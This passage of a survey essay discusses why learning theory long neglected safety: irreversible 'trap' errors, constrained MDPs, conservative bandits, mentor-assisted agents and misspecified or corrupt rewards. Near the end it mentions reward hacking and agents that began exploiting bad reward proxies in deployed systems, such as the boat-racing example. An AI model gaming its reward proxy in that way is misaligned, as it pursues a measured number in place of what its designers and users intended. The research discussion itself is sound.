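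In *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2024), Plaut and colleagues wrote that theoretical work on irreversible costs "remains limited". They cite four papers that combine Bayesian inference with asking for help, and they knew of only two theoretical papers on irreversibility without Bayesian inference. One is Maillard's work on rollouts. In the other, Grinsztajn and co-authors (2021) estimate from the order of events which changes an agent can undo. If a vase always appears intact before it appears broken in the records, the agent can infer that it cannot restore the vase. Grinsztajn's paper has no regret guarantee.

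People who write about a neglected subject have a reason to stress the neglect, so the standard textbooks are a useful check. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, covers the theory of bandits in 38 chapters, but has no heading or index entry for safety, constraints or conservative exploration, even though both men had co-written *Conservative Bandits* four years before the book came out. The January 2022 draft of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, has 17 chapters, and none of its headings refers to safety or constrained MDPs. (Its section "Conservative Policy Iteration" is about a method that changes the policy in small steps.) A book can discuss a subject in its notes without giving it a heading, so the contents pages show only that safety is not a main topic of either book.

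Limits on expected cost are a partial exception to this neglect. Papers with regret or sample-complexity bounds for CMDPs have appeared steadily since 2020, including at least five in 2026. According to *Safe Learning*, by Plaut and colleagues, most theorists deal with Heaven or Hell by assuming that every error is recoverable. A smaller group gives the agent prior knowledge, mainly in CMDPs, and an even smaller group lets it ask for help.

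### A problem with no agreed assumption

Plaut and colleagues suggest that the scarcity may come from the difficulty of saying how an agent should learn about new actions without trying them. The problem has no solution without further assumptions, so every positive theorem has to add some, and researchers have added very different ones. The results in CMDPs with no violations need a strictly safe policy, regular resets and observable costs. The results for the agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states need none of these, but they need a mentor and a way to measure similarity. Because the assumptions differ, a better theorem of one kind doesn't improve the other.

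The history of conservative learning supports this explanation, because theorists were willing to study a safety requirement where it had a good solution. In the full-information setting, the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned, as an investor can look up the returns of funds she did not buy. Wu and colleagues cite a series of papers from 2005 to 2014 on keeping such a learner close to a default action. The learner can hold its total loss relative to the default below a constant, however long it runs, with almost no increase in its regret against the best action. In a bandit problem, the learner has to try an action to learn about it, and Lattimore showed in 2015 that the same protection then adds far more regret.

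Work on MDPs with infinitely many states followed a similar course. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko proved a regret bound for them by assuming that all errors are recoverable and that similar states behave similarly. More than a decade later, *Safe Learning* gave a bound that allows traps but adds a mentor. Plaut and colleagues point out that the two bounds have the same exponent of $T$.

But other problems with no general solution have entered the mainstream. An adversary who picks the right answer at random in every round defeats any online learner, and theorists responded by restricting the class of possible rules until learning became possible. They have also sorted families of problems by difficulty. In partial monitoring, to which Lattimore and Szepesvári give a chapter, the learner sees a signal related to its loss but not the loss itself. For example, a shop that sets a price learns whether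 a customer bought the product, but not how much that customer would have paid. The theory divides such games into trivial, easy, hard and hopeless ones. Theorists have proved that in a hopeless game every learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and they treat this result as part of the subject rather than a reason to avoid it.

So the impossibility of learning in a world with traps cannot be the whole explanation, and the lack of an agreed assumption probably matters more. A mathematician can check on paper whether a class of rules is simple enough to learn, but whether a mentor is safe, or a designer knows a safe policy, depends on the particular hospital or road where the agent will act. This may be why no assumption about traps has become as standard as the assumption of a finite diameter. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the variety of assumptions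 in the literature.

### One number to compare

New regret bounds are easy to compare with old ones. In 2010, UCRL2 left a gap of order $\sqrt{DS}$ between its upper bound and the lower bound. Closing that gap was a clear goal for other researchers, and Boone and Zhang reached it in 2024. Lattimore and Szepesvári devote five chapters of their book to lower bounds for bandits with finitely many arms. Matching a lower bound is a good research problem because a doctoral student can tell in advance what would count as success. Such problems plausibly drew researchers towards regret and away from safety, but neither textbook makes this claim.

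Evaluating a safe learning algorithm requires at least two numbers, its regret and its total violation. If one algorithm has a regret of 100 and a total violation of 50, and another has a regret of 200 and no violations, we can't say which is better without deciding how much extra regret to accept to avoid violations.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. García and Fernández found about a dozen notions of risk, including the variance of the return, the worst possible return, the chance of entering an error state and the agent's inability to return to where it was. They concluded that a common benchmark is hard to design because methods with different aims produce different safe policies.

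Two examples in their survey show how far the definitions can diverge. In Heger's example, two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving aside a small discounted term they share, and worst possible returns of 44 and 310. The first is better by 1 under the usual criterion, and the second is better by 266 under the worst-case criterion. In Geibel and Wysotzki's example, an agent on a grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends if it enters an error state. A policy that heads straight for an error state nearly always earns 0, so it would look safe if judged by the variance of its returns. The worst possible return doesn't distinguish the policies either, because the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction and any policy can end with 0. A researcher therefore has to measure the chance of an error directly.

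Averaging persists even when researchers change the objective. A bandit paper by Barman and co-authors (2023), which Plaut and colleagues discuss, uses the geometric mean of the payoffs. This multiplies payoffs instead of adding them, which seems to suit survival, but the result is still a per-step average. If the chance of surviving each step is 0.9999, the geometric mean is 0.9999 however long the agent runs, yet the chance of surviving 100,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

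The weak point of this explanation is that mainstream research does not really judge algorithms by one number. UCB1 and MOSS are each better by a different standard, and an algorithm with the best expected regret can have a dangerous tail in its regret distribution. Matching upper and lower bounds are also possible in safe exploration. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound for conservative bandits in their first paper on the subject, and Zuo and Stradi did the same for learners that never exceed the cost limit. In both cases they fixed the safety requirement and minimized regret, which makes algorithms easy to compare. Researchers can therefore work with two quantities once they agree on which one to fix.

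### Errors that cost little

In the best-known uses of bandit algorithms, a bad choice loses a click. Lattimore and Szepesvári call clinical trials "an important application for the future", but report that large technology companies already use the algorithms for news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement. The opening examples in *Reinforcement Learning* are navigation, conversation and strategic games such as chess and poker. When each error does so little harm, it makes sense to minimize the average loss over a long run. A theorist who thinks in terms of these examples will rarely have reason to ask about permanent harm, though this is an inference.

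Companies also had a safeguard that required no new theory. Wu and colleagues describe the usual practice of showing a new page to a small, fixed share of visitors for some time. If the share is 10%, even a page that earns nothing reduces income by only about 10%. When the two pages are almost equally good, however, the test may take too long to tell them apart, and a company that stops early gives up part of the possible gain. Still, a company that could tolerate some delay had no pressing need for conservative bandits.

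Researchers sometimes ignored crashes during learning, even expensive ones. García and Fernández mention the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The organizers scored each entry only on its performance after the learning phase, so earlier crashes did not lower its score. The winning entry reduced crashes by starting from policies copied from error-free teachers, but the rules did not require this.

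Thompson began with medical treatments, and Robbins later returned to them. The possibility of harmful errors was therefore clear from the start, but the theory still developed around the sum of losses.

The structure of the bandit model may explain this neglect better than indifference does. When the model is applied to medical treatment, each patient is a new round. A death is permanent for the patient, but it doesn't change which treatments the doctor can offer the next one, so it adds only a single bad result to the total regret. Theorists could therefore take medical harm seriously and still see no reason to model traps.

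Researchers also studied safety in low-stakes settings. *Conservative Bandits* is about a company that might run out of cash, and its other examples are dialogue systems, educational games and factory production. It is easier to express a company's need to avoid bankruptcy mathematically than a hospital's limit on acceptable injuries, so the commercial problem may have been easier to start with.

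### The reward as part of the problem

*Reinforcement Learning* includes the reward function in its definition of an MDP, so an agent that maximizes the reward has solved the problem. A mistake in the reward is then the designer's mistake in describing the task.

The textbook's example of a conversational agent illustrates this division of labour. For a travel assistant, the natural reward is 1 if it books the trip and 0 otherwise, perhaps adjusted for price or quality. An assistant that books the wrong dates would still get the full basic reward. In more general conversation, the reward is ultimately whether the other people found the exchange satisfactory. The theory takes this reward as given, but in practice somebody has to measure satisfaction, and the errors that Fluri and colleagues study arise in that measurement.

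Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, justified the practice in general terms with his reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. In 2023, Bowling and co-authors worked out which goals fit this description. The preferences have to satisfy the classical axioms of expected utility and a further condition on how they treat the passage of time.

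One of the classical axioms, continuity, matters a great deal for catastrophe. Suppose a person prefers a larger profit to the status quo and prefers the status quo to a fatal accident. The axiom requires that some sufficiently small chance of the accident be acceptable in exchange for the profit. If the profit is worth 1, the status quo 0 and the accident $-M$, an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the gamble whenever the probability of an accident is below

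$$\frac{1}{1+M}.$$

If the penalty $M$ is a million, the agent accepts risks just under one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never to zero, so no finite reward can express an absolute ban. Many people would say that nobody holds such a ban, since everyone who drives accepts a small risk of death. Even if they are right, the hypothesis establishes only that a suitable reward exists for goals that satisfy the axioms. It does not help a designer find that reward or predict what happens when an agent maximizes a slightly different one.

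"Misspecification" in this field usually means that a simple formula fits the true rewards badly, rather than that the reward differs from what the designers intended. The Lattimore and Szepesvári index, for example, has an entry for the misspecified linear bandit but none for unintended rewards.

However, some accepted parts of the theory do not assume that the agent sees the correct reward. In partial monitoring, the agent never sees its loss. In inverse reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning* covers in its chapter on imitation, the agent watches an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

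Partial monitoring and inverse reinforcement learning both give the agent another reliable source of information. In partial monitoring, the learner starts with a table that lists the loss for every combination of its action and the adversary's choice. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner trusts the expert. Without such a source, the impossibility theorem of Everitt and colleagues about corrupt rewards applies. Theorists may therefore have neglected bad proxies for the same reason they neglected traps. They can make progress only by assuming an additional source of information, and no particular source has become standard.

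### Safety as somebody else's subject

A theorist could also regard safety as a problem for control engineers. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues write that safe control has a long history, while safe reinforcement learning is at an early stage. Control engineers usually begin with a model of the machine and a limit on the model's error. One of their tools is the Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy. A ball in a bowl can't climb over the rim if it never gains energy, and a controller that keeps the Lyapunov function from rising similarly keeps the machine within a safe region.

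Researchers applied this idea to CMDPs in 2018 and 2019. Efroni and colleagues note that some of the resulting algorithms are approximately safe throughout learning, but their convergence is hard to analyze and "the regret analysis is lacking". Other practical methods include Constrained Policy Optimization (2017), which is designed to improve the policy at each update while respecting the constraints, and several that use the Lagrangian.

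Experimental researchers also worked on safety. In 2016, Amodei and co-authors listed safe exploration and reward hacking among five practical problems in AI safety. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that records costs separately from rewards. Brunke and co-authors reviewed safe learning in robotics in 2022, covering control theory and reinforcement learning together. A theorist who preferred to work on regret could reasonably believe that other capable researchers were already taking care of safety.

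The division of work between fields only partly explains why these questions stayed marginal. Practical work also drew theorists in. Efroni and colleagues say they analyzed Lagrangian methods because the methods were widely used, even though they could prove only weak guarantees for them. The neighbouring fields also did not cover the hardest case, in which a mistake does permanent damage. A robot in Safety Gym that touches a hazard incurs a cost and carries on, so the benchmark has no traps. Control engineers can rule out permanent damage only to the extent that their model of the machine is right, and an agent in an unfamiliar world has no such model.

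### What safe algorithms take from the standard theory

The best defence of mainstream regret theory is that researchers use its results to build safe algorithms. An agent can't judge whether an action is safe without knowing how uncertain its estimates are, and the confidence intervals that measure this uncertainty come from regret theory.

| Standard tool | Later safe method | What the tool does there |
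|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals of UCB | Conservative UCB, by Wu and colleagues | The lower ends show whether a trial could push earnings below the floor |
| Plausible MDPs of UCRL2 | The first CMDP algorithm of Efroni and colleagues | The learner plans with the most favourable CMDP that fits its data |
| Prediction with few right answers | The agent of Plaut and colleagues that asks for help | The agent needs answers on only a fraction of the steps |
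| Thompson sampling | Kosoy's delegative learning | It proposes an action, which the agent then checks against the advisor's behaviour |

The defence is strongest for agents that can ask for help. The reductions in *Safe Learning* work with any standard prediction algorithm that has suitable guarantees, so a better algorithm for harmless errors immediately yields a better one for permanent errors. Plaut and colleagues conclude more generally that if a class of policies is learnable when catastrophe is impossible, an agent with a mentor can use that class to avoid catastrophe, provided that it can transfer what it learns between similar states. If they are right, decades of work on harmless errors also helped prepare the field to deal with harmful ones.

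The impossibility results come from the same line of work. The proof for Heaven or Hell compares two worlds that look the same to the agent until it is too late. Lai and Robbins used a similar comparison to prove their 1985 lower bound, and Everitt and colleagues used one for corrupt rewards.

The dates weaken the defence somewhat. UCB1 appeared in 2002, and Conservative UCB, which only adds a budget check to it, appeared 14 years later. The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues came ten years after UCRL2. Plaut and colleagues credit the idea behind their first reduction to a 2005 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors. These long delays suggest that few people were trying to combine the available ideas. The clear exception is the guarantee for classes with finite VC dimension. It depends on a theorem about smooth sequences of states that Haghtalab and co-authors published in 2024, so it could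 not have come much earlier.

### Safety as one more rate

A less flattering reading is that theorists did take up safety, but in a form that suited their existing methods. Efroni and colleagues define one regret for lost reward and another for broken constraints, which makes harm a second quantity to bound with the same kind of proof. In their table of results, the two bounds are identical for two of the four algorithms. They add that conservative exploration is a special case of a CMDP and that fairness constraints sometimes are as well, so concerns with different origins lead to the same sort of bound.

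This formulation doesn't capture the fact that a catastrophe can end learning. In "bandits with knapsacks" problems, which theorists have studied since 2013, the learner has a fixed budget of some resource and has to stop when it runs out. Efroni and colleagues point out that their setting has no such budget, and that the length of learning does not depend on how much the learner violates the constraints in total. Their opening example is a car that should avoid leaving the road, speeding and colliding with other cars, but in their model the car begins each new episode as usual no matter how many times it has collided.

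The formulation that many later researchers adopted relaxes the safety requirement. It allows some violations because the agent does not know the CMDP and so cannot tell exactly whether a policy meets the constraints. Its proponents also remark that the earlier conservative algorithms have strong guarantees but perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious. Much of the subsequent work has focused on improving bounds. For example, the 2026 analysis of S-OPS improved an earlier bound for the same algorithm, and the slow rate for primal-dual algorithms gives researchers a reason to look for a faster one.

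This reading is unfair to part of the literature. Efroni and colleagues drew attention to the difference between weak and strong violations, although a table with only weak bounds would have been simpler and favoured the practical algorithms. Other researchers then eliminated violations by making stronger assumptions. The step-wise constraints of Zuo and colleagues even forbid actions that lead to a state with no safe choices, which is close to forbidding traps within an episode. Theorists also have to make a vague concern measurable before they can prove a theorem about it. On balance, absorption describes well what happened to limits on expected cost, but it fits traps and bad proxies poorly because most theorists left those out of the standard problem.

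### The order of events

Publication dates offer a rough test of these explanations. If the lack of a shared formulation was the obstacle, work should have increased once one existed, and this is broadly what happened with CMDPs. After Efroni and colleagues' paper in March 2020, Tao Liu and co-authors obtained zero violations in 2021, Vaswani and colleagues settled the sample complexity of learning with a simulator in 2022, and a series of results on strong regret and safe baselines followed.

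But the growth built on earlier work. Efroni and colleagues present two of their algorithms as extensions of research on bandits with constraints. They also cite a paper from the same year by Zheng and Ratliff, whose method is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints at every step when the agent already knows the transition probabilities. At least two groups were therefore working on the problem at the time of the supposed turning point. Machine learning as a whole was also expanding quickly, so more papers on the problem does not imply a larger share of attention.

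Altman's book set out the CMDP in 1999, so theorists had a shared definition of a constrained problem for two decades before regret bounds for unknown CMDPs became common. In 2020 they gained a way to score a learner on such a problem, with a rate for each regret. This timing suggests that the questions stayed marginal more because comparable numbers were missing than because assumptions were, at least for limits on expected cost. However, regret bounds for ordinary MDPs also had to come first, and UCRL2 dates only from 2010.

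Work on permanent errors, by contrast, produced no common formulation. Kosoy (2019), Maillard and colleagues (2019), and Cohen and Hutter (2020) each used a different model of the helper. The papers that Plaut and colleagues cite, plus their own two, average about one a year from 2018 to 2025. That count is too small to establish that the lack of an agreed assumption kept the subject small, but it fits that explanation.

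The theory of faulty rewards seems to have followed practice. Everitt and colleagues wrote about corrupt rewards in 2017, shortly after the boat-racing program became a memorable example among researchers. The theorems about learned reward models appeared in 2024 and 2025, when developers were already using such models to train chatbots. Theorists turned to bad proxies after agents had begun to exploit them in systems people used, which supports the view that the choice of applications shaped the theory.
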